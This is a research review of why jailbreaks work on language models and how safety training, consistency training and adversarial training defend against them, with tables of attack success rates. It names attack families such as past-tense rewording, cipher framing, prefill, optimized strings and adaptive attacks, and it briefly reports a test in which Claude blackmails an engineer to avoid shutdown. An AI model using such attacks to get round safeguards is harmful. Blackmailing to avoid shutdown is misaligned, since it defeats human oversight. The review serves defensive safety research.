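The student didn't learn directly from the teacher's safety data, so shared safety data can't explain the increase. The result would be more convincing with a control in which the student learns from a third model instead. The student's jailbreaks should then transfer better to that model but not to the original teacher. If they also transferred better to the original teacher, the cause might be that fine-tuning in general changes which jailbreaks are strong on the student.

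### Are shared representations a rival explanation?

Angell and colleagues conclude that jailbreaks are "not merely" the result of safety training failing to generalize out of distribution, and that the deeper flaw is in how models represent their inputs. Their distillation experiment does show that a model's vulnerability to particular jailbreaks doesn't always depend only on its safety data. But a flaw in representation may be why safety training generalizes poorly.

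A model tends to apply what it learns about one prompt to others that it represents similarly. That may be why ordinary refusal training didn't help against the code format in Chua and colleagues' experiments, where the models represented such prompts much like harmless ones. A second model that represented prompts the same way would have the same weakness, even if another company had trained it on different refusals. On this reading, shared representations make safety training fail on the same prompts across models, and Angell and colleagues have found a cause of poor generalization rather than a competing explanation for jailbreaks.

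Competing objectives can also explain the transfer. The teacher's harmless answers reflect how it follows instructions and continues text. A student that learns to do these things in the same way may become vulnerable to the same kinds of jailbreaks.

It is also unclear whether representations are what matters. Gupta, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Adversarial Transfer*, point out that models can behave identically but have different representations. Suppose a simple model turns an input x into a vector φ(x) and computes its output as w · φ(x). A second model could transform the vector with any invertible matrix Q and compensate in its output weights:

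(Qᵀw) · (Q⁻¹φ(x)) = w · φ(x).

Any change to the input affects both models equally, so an attack written as text transfers perfectly, while one that changes the internal vector directly usually doesn't. In Gupta and colleagues' experiments, attacks that inserted optimized vectors into one language model mostly failed on others. Text jailbreaks may therefore transfer because models trained on similar data behave alike, even if their representations differ. This would explain why some of Angell and colleagues' dissimilar pairs also showed strong transfer. Distillation doesn't show whether similar behavior or similar representations cause transfer, because it makes both more like the teacher's.

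A model's responses alone can also predict its vulnerability to jailbreaks. *Jailbreak susceptibility prediction and mitigation via the behavioral geometry of models* (Helm, Liu and Yang, 2026) compared models from 24 providers by the text of their responses. Models that responded similarly tended to have similar attack success rates. Responses to harmless prompts predicted these rates about as well as responses to a typical category of harmful prompts. However, the paper predicted how often each model failed, not which prompts it failed on.

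Researchers could test whether representations explain poor generalization by measuring how far each jailbreak is from the safety-training prompts inside each model. If they do, then when a jailbreak works on only one of two models with the same safety data, that model should represent it as farther from the harmful requests it learned to refuse than the other model does. This test is possible now because the identical-training study's models and both of its safety datasets are public.

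## Experiments that widen the safety-training data

If the hypothesis is correct, more varied safety data should reduce failures even on kinds of prompts that the new data leaves out. Many experiments don't fully test this, because they use new harmful requests in testing but disguise them in the same ways as the training requests. A good result may therefore show only that the model has learned to recognize those disguises.

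### More refusals of the same kind

Wang, Qin and colleagues (2025), in *Leveraging Reasoning with Guidelines to Elicit and Utilize Knowledge*, measured what refusal training achieves by itself. They fine-tuned the pretrained version of Llama 3.1 8B on plainly worded harmful requests with short refusals, mixed with ordinary helpful conversations. The smaller data set had 800 harmful requests and 2,500 helpful conversations, and the larger had 5,000 and 30,000.

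They tested the model on plain requests and on four kinds of jailbreak: prompts collected from the web, a prompt that tells the model to pretend to talk in cipher, past-tense questions, and persuasive prompts. The table gives attack success rates. Its last two columns show a different way of scoring the model and a different kind of training, both explained below.

| Test | Refusal training, smaller set | Refusal training, larger set | Larger set, best of 64 answers | Reasoning training, larger set |
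|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain requests | 7.5% | 3.5% | 1.5% | 0.0% |
| Web jailbreaks | 31.5% | 45.5% | 5.0% | 4.0% |
| Pretend cipher | 50.0% | 58.0% | 16.5% | 0.0% |
| Past tense | 66.0% | 50.0% | 20.0% | 17.0% |
| Persuasion | 84.0% | 92.0% | 32.0% | 44.0% |

Even the smaller set taught the model to refuse most plain requests. The larger set improved its handling of plain requests and past-tense questions but made the other three attacks more successful. The hypothesis predicts that more data of the same kind won't help much with unfamiliar prompts, but not that it will make attacks more successful. The larger set also had six helpful examples for every harmful one, compared with about three in the smaller set. The extra practice at helping may explain the increase, which would fit the competing-objectives explanation.

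Refusal training this simple poorly represents the safety training companies do. In the same tests, Meta's own safety-trained Llama 3 8B answered only 2 percent of the web jailbreaks and none of the pretend-cipher prompts, but it still answered 21 percent of the past-tense questions and 32 percent of the persuasion prompts.

### What the best of many answers shows

The model might have failed because it didn't know enough to handle these prompts, or because it didn't use what it knew. To find out, Wang and colleagues sampled many answers to each prompt and kept the safest. With 128 samples, attack success fell by an average of 60 percent. They conclude that the model learned enough about safety in pretraining, but that refusal training doesn't get it to use that knowledge consistently. This matches the subtler version of the hypothesis, in which the model recognizes harm in a wider range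 of prompts than it refuses.

However, picking the best answer makes the model look much safer than it is. If a model complies with a prompt with probability q each time, the chance that all N answers are harmful is

q^N.

If a prompt counts as a failure only when the model complies in every sample, a model that complies 97 percent of the time would seem to fail on only 14 percent of prompts with 64 samples each, and on 2 percent with 128. A low failure rate therefore shows only that the model sometimes refuses.

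Errors by the judge add to the problem. Wang and colleagues scored answers with Llama Guard 3, a safety classifier. If it wrongly accepted 5 percent of harmful answers, independently each time, at least one of 64 harmful answers would pass as safe 96 percent of the time. Real errors on the same prompt tend to occur together, so the true effect is probably smaller.

An occasional refusal also doesn't show that the model refused because it detected the harm. A useful control would be to put harmless requests in the same disguises and sample just as many answers. If the model refused those about as often, its refusals of harmful requests would be little evidence that it had detected the harm.

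Wang and colleagues also plotted the model's activations. Plain harmful requests were separate from helpful ones, but the jailbreaks overlapped with the helpful requests. They argue that this makes the distance between training and test prompts large, where distance is a term in the error bound from domain adaptation. They blame the short refusals, which are so easy to imitate that the model can learn them through superficial shortcuts. The plot supports this explanation but doesn't prove it, because prompts that overlap in two dimensions may still differ in the thousands that the plot leaves out.

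### Training on reasoning about safety

Wang and colleagues' remedy was to keep the harmful requests and change the answers. They gave GPT-4o each request with guidelines to reason about it step by step, reflect on that reasoning, score how safe the reasoning was from 0 to 1, and base the final answer on the score. Other models then filtered out responses that didn't follow the guidelines or didn't refuse. The researchers trained Llama on the remaining responses without the guidelines, so that it would learn to reason this way unprompted.

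Average success across the four attacks fell from 61 percent with refusal training to 16 percent with reasoning training. On a 70-billion-parameter Llama, it fell from 69 to 15 percent. Neither model had trained on these attacks, so the improvement carried over to new kinds of prompt. But both kinds of training used an equally narrow range of harmful requests. So a narrow range of prompts can't be the whole reason that refusal training generalizes poorly, and the answers a model learns to give also matter.

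Wang and colleagues also added the guidelines in stages, using the smaller data set. Reasoning steps alone cut the success rate of the pretend cipher from 50 to 2.5 percent, but that of the web jailbreaks only from 31.5 to 30 percent. Adding reflection and safety scores lowered the web jailbreaks' success rate to 11 percent, and requiring the answer to follow the score lowered it to 4.5 percent.

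Before that last step, the model sometimes correctly identified a request as harmful and complied anyway. In one example, it gave its reasoning the lowest possible safety score and then wrote the harmful answer. Training had to teach the model to act on its assessments, much as the measurements of role-play attacks would suggest.

The reasoning-trained model did less well against an attack in which another model keeps rewriting the request. The attack succeeded 68 percent of the time, compared with 96 percent after refusal training. Wang and colleagues noticed that most of the successful rewrites invented a role or scenario, so they put a guideline about this before each query. The success rate fell to 14 percent on the reasoning-trained model and stayed at 96 percent on the refusal-trained one. This suggests that a model trained to reason can apply a new rule when a refusal-trained model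 doesn't. It isn't evidence about unanticipated attacks, because they wrote the guideline after seeing the failures.

The reasoning-trained model scored slightly higher on average in coding, mathematics and tool use (51.4 against 49.1). Those tests don't measure over-refusal, because they contain no harmless requests that sound dangerous. In Fu and colleagues' tests, training on safety reasoning greatly increased over-refusal.

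### Kinds of harm that the data barely covers

In *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment*, Kumar, Smith and Yadav (2026) also changed how models learn from safety data without adding more. Their study is especially useful here because they measured how much the test prompts differed from the training prompts.

They began with two widely used public sets of preference data and found that most of the labels were unsuitable for teaching refusal. In one set, 82.2 percent of the preferred answers were themselves unsafe, because the label marked only the less harmful of two answers. In the other, 87.2 percent of the rejected answers were safe, because the labels reflected helpfulness. Removing the unsuitable pairs left 10,931 of 92,840 pairs. Some failures that look like poor generalization may therefore come from training on unsuitable labels.

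The researchers used three open models with 8 to 9 billion parameters, in versions that other developers had altered to remove refusals. Each model first answered every training prompt, and the researchers scored how easy the example was for that model:

margin = similarity(model's answer, safe answer) − similarity(model's answer, unsafe answer).

They then sorted the examples from easy to hard and trained the model in three stages with direct preference optimization. Within each stage, they gradually added harder examples. This method penalizes the model for drifting from a reference model, and between stages they replaced that reference with the newly trained model.

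The tests used three standard sets of harmful requests. A simple classifier could tell the test prompts from the training prompts with an AUC of 0.964 to 0.998, depending on the set, but scored 0.503, close to guessing, when separating two halves of the training data. So the test prompts were clearly out-of-distribution by a measure that doesn't depend on whether the models fail.

After the staged curriculum, the models gave harmful answers on these sets 9.9 percent of the time on average, compared with 23.5 percent after ordinary preference training on the same data. The curriculum also reduced the average success rate of five jailbreak attacks from 37.4 to 20.9 percent, although the researchers had added no jailbreaks to the data. The next table shows the rate of harmful answers for some kinds of harm, pooled across the three models.

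| Kind of harm | Share of training prompts | Ordinary training | Staged curriculum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hate, harassment and violence | 27.4% | 7.1% | 1.4% |
| Illegal activity | 26.1% | 21.6% | 2.6% |
| Physical harm | 12.2% | 8.3% | 1.9% |
| Fraud and deception | 2.5% | 36.2% | 4.5% |
| Malware and cyberattacks | 2.1% | 24.2% | 3.8% |
| Political campaigning | 1.7% | 43.5% | 15.0% |
| Child sexual abuse | 0.9% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

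After ordinary training, models gave harmful answers to 29.7 percent of requests in categories that each made up less than 5 percent of the training data, and to 16.5 percent in the other categories. The hypothesis predicts this difference. But in some of the rare categories, such as political campaigning, it is also less obvious that the model should refuse. And the models never gave harmful answers to requests about child sexual abuse, the rarest category, perhaps because its harm is so obvious.

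The classifier's scores don't correlate with failure rates either. AdvBench was the easiest test set to separate from the training data, yet it had the lowest average failure rate after ordinary training (about 21 percent, compared with 22 and 27 for the others). But the scores are all so close to 1 that they can hardly rank the sets by distance from the training data.

The curriculum seems to have strengthened refusal by a similar factor everywhere, rather than filling particular gaps. The relative drops were nearly identical, at 75 percent in the rare categories and 73 percent in the others. Kumar and colleagues emphasize that the curriculum helped most where training coverage was thinnest, which is true in percentage points, with drops of 22.2 points in the rare categories and 12.1 in the others.

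Resetting the reference model also lets the trained model move farther from where it began, and this alone could explain the gains, regardless of the order of the examples. The researchers tested the two changes separately. Gradual ordering with a fixed reference model reduced harmful answers by 9.7 points on average, while resetting the reference model with random order within each stage reduced them by about 4.5 points. Most of the benefit from ordering came from one model, Qwen3 8B.

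Over-refusal on XSTest, a set of harmless requests that sound dangerous, was between 0 and 1.6 percent under both kinds of training, so the improvement didn't come from refusing everything. Scores on a test of general knowledge fell by 0.9 to 3.0 points.

### One answer for the plain request and its disguise

Consistency training widens the range of prompts directly. A developer takes a harmful request that the model refuses, disguises it, and trains the model to treat the disguised version as it treats the plain one. Irpan, Turner and colleagues (2025), in *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks*, compared two ways of doing this. Output matching fine-tunes the model to give its own earlier refusal in response to the disguised request. Activation matching reduces the squared distance between the model's activations on the two prompts,

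‖h(disguised) − h(plain)‖²,

averaged over all layers and over the tokens that end both prompts.

The researchers disguised requests with role play, added text and long lists of harmless requests. They kept only cases where the model refused the plain request but answered the disguised one, which left 830 to 1,330 training examples per model. In the next table, ClearHarm and WildGuardTest are sets of harmful requests. The last column shows how often the models answered WildJailbreak prompts that resemble jailbreaks but are harmless.

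| Model and training | ClearHarm attack success | WildGuardTest attack success | Harmless prompts answered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, original | 67.8% | 47.2% | 98.1% |
| With output matching | 2.9% | 8.4% | 73.1% |
| With activation matching | 52.2% | 24.0% | 95.2% |
| Gemma 3 27B, original | 76.4% | 55.5% | 97.1% |
| With output matching | 11.0% | 18.4% | 89.4% |
| With activation matching | 56.3% | 38.7% | 100.0% |

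Output matching nearly eliminated successful attacks on Gemini, but the model also began refusing about a quarter of the harmless prompts. Irpan and colleagues left out the harmless examples that developers usually add to prevent this, and they expect including them would help. With Gemma, output matching reduced successful attacks by less and caused a smaller increase in refusals of harmless prompts.

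The tests combined results for jailbreaks used in training and new ones, so we can't see directly how well the training generalized. But the low overall success rate limits how often the new jailbreaks could have succeeded. For example, if they made up at least a fifth of the ClearHarm test, at most 14.5 percent of them succeeded on Gemini after output matching.

Even if consistency training clearly succeeded on new jailbreaks, the result would fit both accounts. Disguised requests are less familiar than plain ones, but many also push the model to comply, so the training may teach a model to recognize more requests or to resist more pressure. A related experiment on sycophancy, the tendency to agree with a user's mistaken opinion, offers a clue. Output matching made the activations for the two versions of a prompt less alike, so a model can learn to answer two prompts the same way without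 representing them the same way.

*On-Policy Consistency Training Improves LLM Safety with Minimal Capability Degradation* replaces the fixed refusals with feedback on what the model currently writes. The model answers the disguised request, and a frozen copy of the original model, which sees only the plain request, scores each token. Training reduces

log π(token | disguised request) − log π₀(token | plain request),

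where π is the model in training and π₀ is the frozen copy. If the model starts to comply, it produces tokens that the copy would almost never write after the plain request, and the difference becomes large.

The researchers trained three models on 100 harmful requests disguised with role play or invented scenarios, then tested them on 100 others disguised in the same way. The on-policy method reduced attack success from between 32 and 38 percent to at most 1.1 percent, and ordinary output matching reduced it to at most 4.1 percent. The methods differed more when the researchers trained a separate attacker against each defended model. On two Qwen models, these attacks succeeded 16.9 and 12.0 percent of the time after output matching, compared with 0 and 1.2 percent after the on-policy method.

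That attacker also learned from examples of role play and invented scenarios. The experiment therefore shows that the training carries over to new requests and wordings within one broad family of attacks, but not whether the defended models would refuse an encoded request.

The training also harmed the models' performance more than the paper's title suggests. With the on-policy method, Qwen3-8B's score on a mathematics test fell from 80.8 to 59.2 percent. With output matching, GPT-oss-20b's score fell from 90.6 to 6.8 percent, so its perfect record against the attacker means little. The paper reports that output matching made this model refuse far more harmless requests, but it gives no over-refusal rates for the models trained against jailbreaks.

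Whether matching outputs or activations works better seems to depend on the model. In *Mitigating Adaptive Attacks against Reasoning Models with Activation Consistency Training* (2026), activation matching reduced the success rate of fixed attacks on Qwen3-8B from 62.6 percent to zero, while output matching reduced it to 18.4 percent. On GPT-oss-20b, output matching reduced the rate to zero and activation matching to 4.5 percent. These rates cover only harmful requests, so a model that refused everything would also score perfectly.

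### Does the training carry over to other failures?

A stricter test of generalization is whether training against one kind of failure protects against another. Gautam, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *Consistency Training Along the Transformer Stack*, ran this test on Gemma 3 27B. Output matching on jailbreak data reduced the increase in compliance caused by prefill attacks from 52 to 34 percentage points, and reduced a measure of sycophancy by more than half. But it didn't reduce jailbreaks on ClearHarm, which succeeded 49 percent of the time before training and 51 percent after.

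That is puzzling, because Irpan and colleagues used output matching on the same model and cut the success rate of ClearHarm attacks from 76.4 to 11.0 percent. The jailbreaks and fine-tuning details differed, and either difference could matter. How well output matching works seems to depend heavily on how researchers implement it.

Gautam and colleagues also trained the model to stay calm when a user repeatedly rejected its answers. Jailbreak success rose from 49 to 87 percent. They suggest that the model learned to keep engaging under pressure, which is useful when a user is dissatisfied but harmful when the model should refuse. The competing-objectives account predicts this kind of effect, because the training strengthened a goal that conflicts with refusing. But further fine-tuning can also weaken refusal in general, so a control model trained on unrelated conversations would make the result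 more convincing.

Scores on tests of general ability, which covered knowledge and conversation, barely changed for any of these models. Those tests don't measure whether the models refused harmless requests more often.

### Large collections of jailbreaks

Developers can also train on jailbreaks that people have collected, which covers many disguises at once. But in the study that trained models the same way on different data, models trained partly on the WildJailbreak collection refused less often than those trained on other public data, perhaps because the collection includes harmless jailbreak-style prompts. Such prompts help prevent over-refusal, so developers can't simply leave them out. The number of jailbreaks in a data set is therefore a poor predictor of how safe the resulting model will be.

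To learn whether training on many families of jailbreaks helps with unfamiliar attacks, researchers could remove one family at a time from the training data, retrain the model, and test it on the removed family. They would also need to test harmless requests in the same form to check for over-refusal.

Some safety-training data sets also include answers that start out harmful and then turn into refusals, and others include prompts generated by attacking the model during training.

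### Teaching the reasons behind the rules

Training models to reason about safety began before Wang and colleagues' study. OpenAI's *Deliberative alignment* (2024) describes teaching the o-series reasoning models the text of the company's safety policies, then training them to reason about the relevant parts before answering. If jailbreaks succeed because models learn refusal from surface features, this should help, since a rule can apply to a prompt that looks nothing like the training examples. The policies also cover what a model may do, which could limit over-refusal.

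Even so, the early o1 models often failed on past-tense questions and ambiguous requests, as earlier sections described. Many of those failures look more like misjudgments about what the rules allow than failures to recognize an unfamiliar prompt.

*Deliberative Alignment is Deep, but Uncertainty Remains* (2026) attributes the unsafe behavior that remains in reasoning models after this training to the base models they were built from. This explanation resembles Kutasov and colleagues' hypothesis that when its safety data leaves gaps, a model falls back on what it learned in pretraining.

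Kutasov and colleagues studied misbehavior rather than jailbreaks, testing Claude in fictional ethical dilemmas where it could, for example, blackmail an engineer to avoid being shut down. Training Claude on similar cases improved its behavior on the test but not on separate audits. Training it to advise people on their own ethical dilemmas also reduced misbehavior on the test, and the improvement carried over better to other situations.

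The content of the answers mattered, as it did in Wang and colleagues' data. Clauday's *Anthropic Says Teaching Why Beats Teaching What*, a summary of the research, reports that training on good responses to cases resembling the test reduced the blackmail rate from 22 to 15 percent. When the responses also included ethical deliberation, the rate fell to 3 percent. About 3 million tokens of the advice data worked as well as 85 million tokens of data resembling the test.

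The advice data is a strong example of generalization because it differs from the test in more than wording. In training, Claude advises a person who faces a dilemma, while in the test Claude faces the dilemma itself. But the result may not extend to jailbreaks, because nobody in the blackmail test asks Claude for the harmful act. To refuse a jailbreak, Claude must also go against a user's instruction. Blackmail rates don't measure over-refusal either, and a model that has learned to deliberate about ethics could hesitate more over harmless requests on sensitive subjects.

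## Adversarial training and tests by adaptive attackers

Adversarial training repeatedly searches for inputs that make the current model fail and trains the model on them, rather than relying on a fixed set of safety examples. This can protect a model against kinds of attack it wasn't trained on, though it usually also makes the model refuse more harmless requests. Attackers who adapt to a particular defense still tend to get past it.

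### The min-max objective

In the notation of Hu, Dornbusch and colleagues (2026), in *Closing the Distribution Gap in Adversarial Training for LLMs*, adversarial training aims for

min_θ E_(x,y)∼q [ max_δ∈Δ L(θ; x + δ, y) ].

Here θ stands for the model's weights, x is a prompt, y is the response to it, and q is the distribution of prompts and responses in the world. For refusal, the loss L is high when the model is likely to comply with a harmful prompt.

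The set Δ contains the changes the simulated attacker may make, such as adding a short string or shifting the prompt's internal vectors by a limited distance. The inner step (max) searches Δ for the change most likely to make the current model comply. The outer step (min) adjusts the weights so that the model refuses despite that change. The old attack may then stop working, so the search starts again on the updated model.

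Training on a fixed collection of jailbreaks leaves out the inner step of adversarial training, the search for new attacks that work on the current model. A model can learn to refuse every jailbreak in the collection and still comply with a slight variation of one.

The protection from adversarial training is limited by what Δ contains and what the search finds. If Δ contains only added strings, the objective gives no direct reason to expect the model to refuse a harmful request rephrased in the past tense. The search can also miss failures inside Δ. Suppose, with invented numbers, that Δ contains 1,000 changes and ten of them defeat the model. A search that tries 50 at random finds at least one of the ten about 40 percent of the time. Once training has fixed nine, the same search finds the last one only 5 percent of the time, so the model will usually look secure. An attacker who can try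 all 1,000 changes will still succeed.

Developers also have to replace q with a finite set of prompts. Hu and colleagues therefore distinguish two sources of error. The training prompts may not cover the real distribution, and the search may not find the worst change to each prompt. The poor-generalization hypothesis is mainly about the first source.

### Early methods

Mazeika, Phan and colleagues (2024), in *HarmBench*, searched over text. Their method, R2D2, trained a 7-billion-parameter model against optimized strings. Finding one such string from scratch took about 20 minutes, so they kept a pool of 180 attack prompts and improved them gradually. At each step they took eight prompts from the pool, ran five rounds of search against the current model, and then updated the model to reduce

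−log(1 − p(harmful answer)) − log p(refusal).

R2D2 training also used ordinary conversations to keep the model useful, and reset a fifth of its pool of attacks every 50 updates to keep them varied. Optimized strings then succeeded 5.9 percent of the time against the trained model, compared with 31.8 percent against Llama 2 7B Chat. R2D2 helped less against attacks unlike the one used in training, such as having another model reword the request.

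Zou, Phan and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Alignment and Robustness with Circuit Breakers*, dropped the search and trained on the model's internal states. They ran text through a frozen copy of the original model and through the model in training, giving activation vectors h₀ and h. On harmful text, training reduced

max(0, cosine similarity of h₀ and h),

which pushes the new states away from the ones that used to produce harmful answers. On harmless text, it reduced the distance between h₀ and h. For models that already refused well, Zou and colleagues removed the requests from some examples and kept only the harmful answers, so that the training would act on states a model reaches after a jailbreak.

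They compared circuit breakers with R2D2 on models built from Mistral 7B. The table gives attack success rates, except in the last row.

| Test | Ordinary refusal training | R2D2 | Circuit breakers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain requests | 57.8% | 16.5% | 4.9% |
| Optimized strings | 88.7% | 7.8% | 11.2% |
| Rewording by another model | 69.5% | 59.9% | 23.3% |
| Translation | 34.1% | 4.7% | 7.3% |
| Prefill | 95.0% | 46.9% | 4.9% |
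| Average of ten tests | 76.7% | 31.7% | 9.8% |
| Conversation score (out of 10) | 7.6 | 6.0 | 7.5 |

R2D2 nearly stopped the kind of attack it trained against but barely affected attacks that reword the request, as the hypothesis predicts. The low figure for translation may only mean that the R2D2 model understood the translations poorly, since it complied with plain requests more often than with translated ones. R2D2 also started from a different version of Mistral, so adversarial training may not explain all of the loss in conversation quality.

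Circuit breakers did well against attacks absent from their training, but they generalized unevenly across categories of harm. When Zou and colleagues trained on one category at a time, protection in the other categories depended largely on how similar those categories were to the one used in training.

Latent adversarial training (LAT) brings back the inner search but runs it on the model's activations. In *Latent Adversarial Training Improves Robustness to Persistent Harmful Behaviors in LLMs*, Sheshadri, Guo and colleagues (2024) looked for small changes to the activations at four layers that would make a harmful answer more likely, then trained the model to refuse with those changes in place. One such change might have the same effect as many different wordings of a prompt. Searching over activations, which are continuous, also takes much less compute than searching over text. R2D2 needed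 about 700 times as many passes through the model as LAT.

On Llama 3 8B, rewording attacks succeeded 8.9 percent of the time before training, 14.3 percent after ordinary refusal training, and 3.3 percent after refusal training combined with LAT and a similar search over the prompt's embeddings. Prefill attacks succeeded 48.8 percent of the time before training, 13.5 percent after ordinary refusal training, and 6.8 percent after the combined training. The training included neither kind of attack, so the extra protection carried over to both.

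The model still answered 99.8 percent of harmless requests in Sheshadri and colleagues' test, but later tests of LAT found much larger losses in usefulness. Hu and colleagues report that a LAT version of Llama 3 8B answered only 44.4 percent of the harmless requests in XSTest, compared with 66.0 percent for the original. *Latent Personality Alignment* (2026) reports that LAT made Llama 2 nearly useless at school mathematics.

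### Better coverage or a better search?

To improve coverage, Hu and colleagues used a diffusion language model, which can fill in a missing prompt for a given answer. For each harmful answer, they generated 1,000 prompts that might naturally lead to it and kept the 16 that worked best on the model they wanted to protect. They then searched for harmful changes to those prompts' embeddings. They also tested the new prompts and the search separately. The results for Llama 3 8B include circuit breakers for comparison.

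| Training | Optimized strings | Random changes | Generated prompts | Any attack | Harmless requests answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None added | 39% | 99% | 98% | 100% | 66.0% |
| Search only | 4% | 0% | 88% | 88% | 46.4% |
| New prompts only | 20% | 88% | 23% | 88% | 53.6% |
| Both | 8% | 0% | 32% | 36% | 46.4% |
| Circuit breakers | 3% | 56% | 92% | 94% | 67.2% |

This is good evidence that coverage and search address different weaknesses. Training with the search alone stopped attacks that make many random changes to a request, but did little against prompts from the diffusion model. Training on the new prompts alone had the opposite effect. (Circuit breakers keep a high score on harmless requests, but their training data included XSTest.)

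The drop from 88 to 36 percent under "any attack" is weaker evidence of generalization, because the most damaging test attack used the same kind of generated prompts as the training. Against the other attacks, training Llama with the full method worked about as well as training it with the search alone. The full method transferred better on Qwen2.5 14B, where rewording succeeded 14 percent of the time after training with the search alone and never after training with the full method. Failures on past-tense and translated requests motivated Hu and colleagues, but their main tests included neither.

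They also varied the number of generated prompts per harmful answer. Increasing it from one to 16 reduced the success rate of generated prompts from 54 to 22 percent, with little change in over-refusal. But using the 16 least effective prompts instead of the 16 most effective gave worse protection than using a single effective prompt. So more variety helps when the added prompts make the model fail.

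LAT usually searches for changes inside the model that lead to one fixed harmful answer. *Target-free Latent Safety Alignment* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) searches for varied changes instead. Its method learns many changes at an early layer and measures the average shift, c, that each one causes at a later layer. It then maximizes the nuclear norm (the sum of the singular values) of the matrix C = [c₁, …, c_K]. This favors changes with different effects, because two shifts of length 1 have a nuclear norm of about 1.41 if they point the same way and 2 if they are perpendicular.

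The training data contained plain harmful requests and no jailbreaks. The next table gives results for Llama 3 8B. The attack columns show average harmfulness scores from 0 to 100, not success rates.

| Training | Translation | Code format | Over-refusal |
|---|---|---|---|
| None added | 10.0 | 22.3 | 10.0% |
| LAT | 4.2 | 19.2 | 38.4% |
| Hu and colleagues' method | 4.1 | 19.0 | 27.4% |
| Varied internal changes | 3.5 | 8.3 | 19.5% |

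The older methods hardly helped against requests disguised as code. HARC also worked poorly against this format, which had produced a weak harm representation in earlier measurements. The new method cut the score by more than half on all three models, but over-refusal roughly doubled on Llama. The true increase may be larger, because some of the training data came from the same collection as the over-refusal test.

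Chen, Wang and colleagues attribute the protection to the variety of the internal changes rather than their number, because the 64 most dissimilar changes protected the model as well as all 512. They didn't report a comparison with 64 changes chosen at random, which might have worked just as well.

### Protection against attacks missing from training

Other recent methods also transfer to new attacks. In *Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models* (2025), a model trained against a fixed attacker soon handled that attacker almost perfectly but did poorly on unfamiliar tests. Training against an attacker that kept learning made the model more robust. *CHASE* (2026) likewise found that training against an attacker that learned its own rewordings without templates protected more broadly than training on fixed templates.

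However, a stronger search for attacks doesn't necessarily find a wider range of them. *PIPETTE* (2026) studied prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that an AI agent reads. Training against attackers with higher success rates and larger sets of attacks didn't reliably produce more robust models, probably because many of the attacks used the same strategies.

These results support the poor-generalization hypothesis, because training that covers more varied failures seems to protect against more kinds of unfamiliar attack. But some methods get broad protection from narrow data. *AttentionSwitch* (2026) learns which of a model's attention heads to strengthen or weaken. It rejected 96.4 percent of attacks on average when trained only on plain harmful requests, and 96.6 percent when its training also included optimized strings and human-written jailbreaks. *Latent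 Personality Alignment* used no harmful requests. It trained models to agree with positive personality traits and reject negative ones, and the success rate of one rewording attack fell from 26 to 6 percent. Training with the traits reversed raised that rate to 38 percent.

A shortage of unusual prompts can't be the whole problem if training without them works this well. These results fit the subtler version of the hypothesis, under which a model needs only a better connection between recognizing harm and refusing. They also fit the rival explanation, since both methods may give safety more weight relative to the user's instructions.

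Over-refusal can help show whether a model has learned a better connection or just a general reluctance to answer. *AttentionSwitch* refused about 10 percent of harmless requests on its over-refusal test. CHASE refused too many harmless story and role-play requests. These framings are common in jailbreaks, which suggests that it partly learned to refuse the framing itself. In the self-play study, a version of Llama 3.1 8B trained without hidden reasoning complied with only about 53 percent of harmless requests. Adversarial training can also make models worse at ordinary work. In *PIPETTE*, it cut an 8-billion-parameter Llama's success on harmless agent tasks from 40 percent to between 15 and 30 percent.

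A model that refuses more often isn't necessarily safer. *The Refusal–Compliance Tradeoff* (2026) compared 21 models and found almost no correlation between how often they refused harmless requests and how often they complied with harmful ones (r = −0.03). The models differ in many other ways, so the result doesn't show what would happen if a developer made one of them refuse more.

### Why the attacker has to adapt

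A collection of known jailbreaks is a biased test of a new defense. People selected those prompts because they worked on earlier models, and the defense's designers may have had the same attacks in mind. A defense can stop all of them and still have other weaknesses. An adaptive attacker studies the particular defense and keeps changing the attack to get past it.

Nasr, Carlini and colleagues found in *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) that adaptive attackers could get past all 12 defenses they tested, and could beat most of the defenses over 90 percent of the time. *Benchmarking Web Agent Defenses Against Adaptive Visual Prompt Injection* (2026) notes similar failures in other defenses that had looked robust against fixed attacks.

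Those 12 defenses included circuit breakers, which had held the average attack success rate on Llama 3 8B to 3.8 percent in their designers' own tests. Generalizing to existing attacks is therefore a much weaker form of robustness than resisting an attacker who adapts to the defense.

Complete products have also been jailbroken. The UK government's AI Security Institute reports in its *Frontier AI Trends Report* that it found universal jailbreaks in every system it tested, although experts took longer to find them for some models and kinds of request. FAR.AI's more recent tests suggest that the best products have improved, though much of the improvement may be due to filters.

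A model's failure under adaptive attack is poor evidence for either explanation of jailbreaks. Let f(x) be the probability that a model complies with a harmful prompt x. Ordinary distribution shift concerns the average of f(x) over some new kind of prompt, such as past-tense questions. An adaptive attacker looks for the maximum of f(x) over all the prompts they can try. Training on a wider range of prompts can bring the average close to 0 while leaving the maximum near 1, as in the example where one change in 1,000 still worked.

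The hypothesis explains the success of average attacks better than that of the strongest ones. It can explain why a simple change of tense works without being tailored to the model. It explains optimized strings less well, because random strings are also unfamiliar but didn't suppress the refusal direction in Arditi and colleagues' experiment.

Attacks found by search don't need competing objectives either. Howe and colleagues fooled models trained only to classify text, which had no conflict between helpfulness and safety to exploit. An attacker can use whatever weakness the search finds, whether a gap in training, a strong tendency to comply, or some accident of the network. A determined attacker might therefore still find it easy to jailbreak a model that generalizes very well on average.

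### Blocking the answer without recognizing the request

A defense may also resist unfamiliar jailbreaks without getting better at recognizing them. Many different prompts can lead to much the same harmful answer, so a developer can try to block the answer instead of recognizing each prompt. Zou and colleagues give this as an advantage of circuit breakers, which need to cover a well-defined set of harmful outputs rather than every prompt that might produce them.

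In *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism*, Orgad, Wei and colleagues (2026) show that the two abilities can be separated. They estimated how much each weight in a model contributed to harmful answers, then set the top contributors to zero, except those that were also important for harmless tasks. This removed only about 0.0005 to 0.001 percent of the weights, or 40,000 to 80,000 in a model with 8 billion.

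The models gave harmful answers much less often under several jailbreaks. A model whose answer had been prefilled went back to refusing, and a model that had also lost its ability to refuse often produced incoherent text. The models could still detect harmful requests and explain why they were harmful. Removing weights identified from one category of harm, such as malware, also reduced harmful answers in other categories. The models mostly kept their general abilities, though they followed instructions less well and refused more harmless requests, including some for financial advice.

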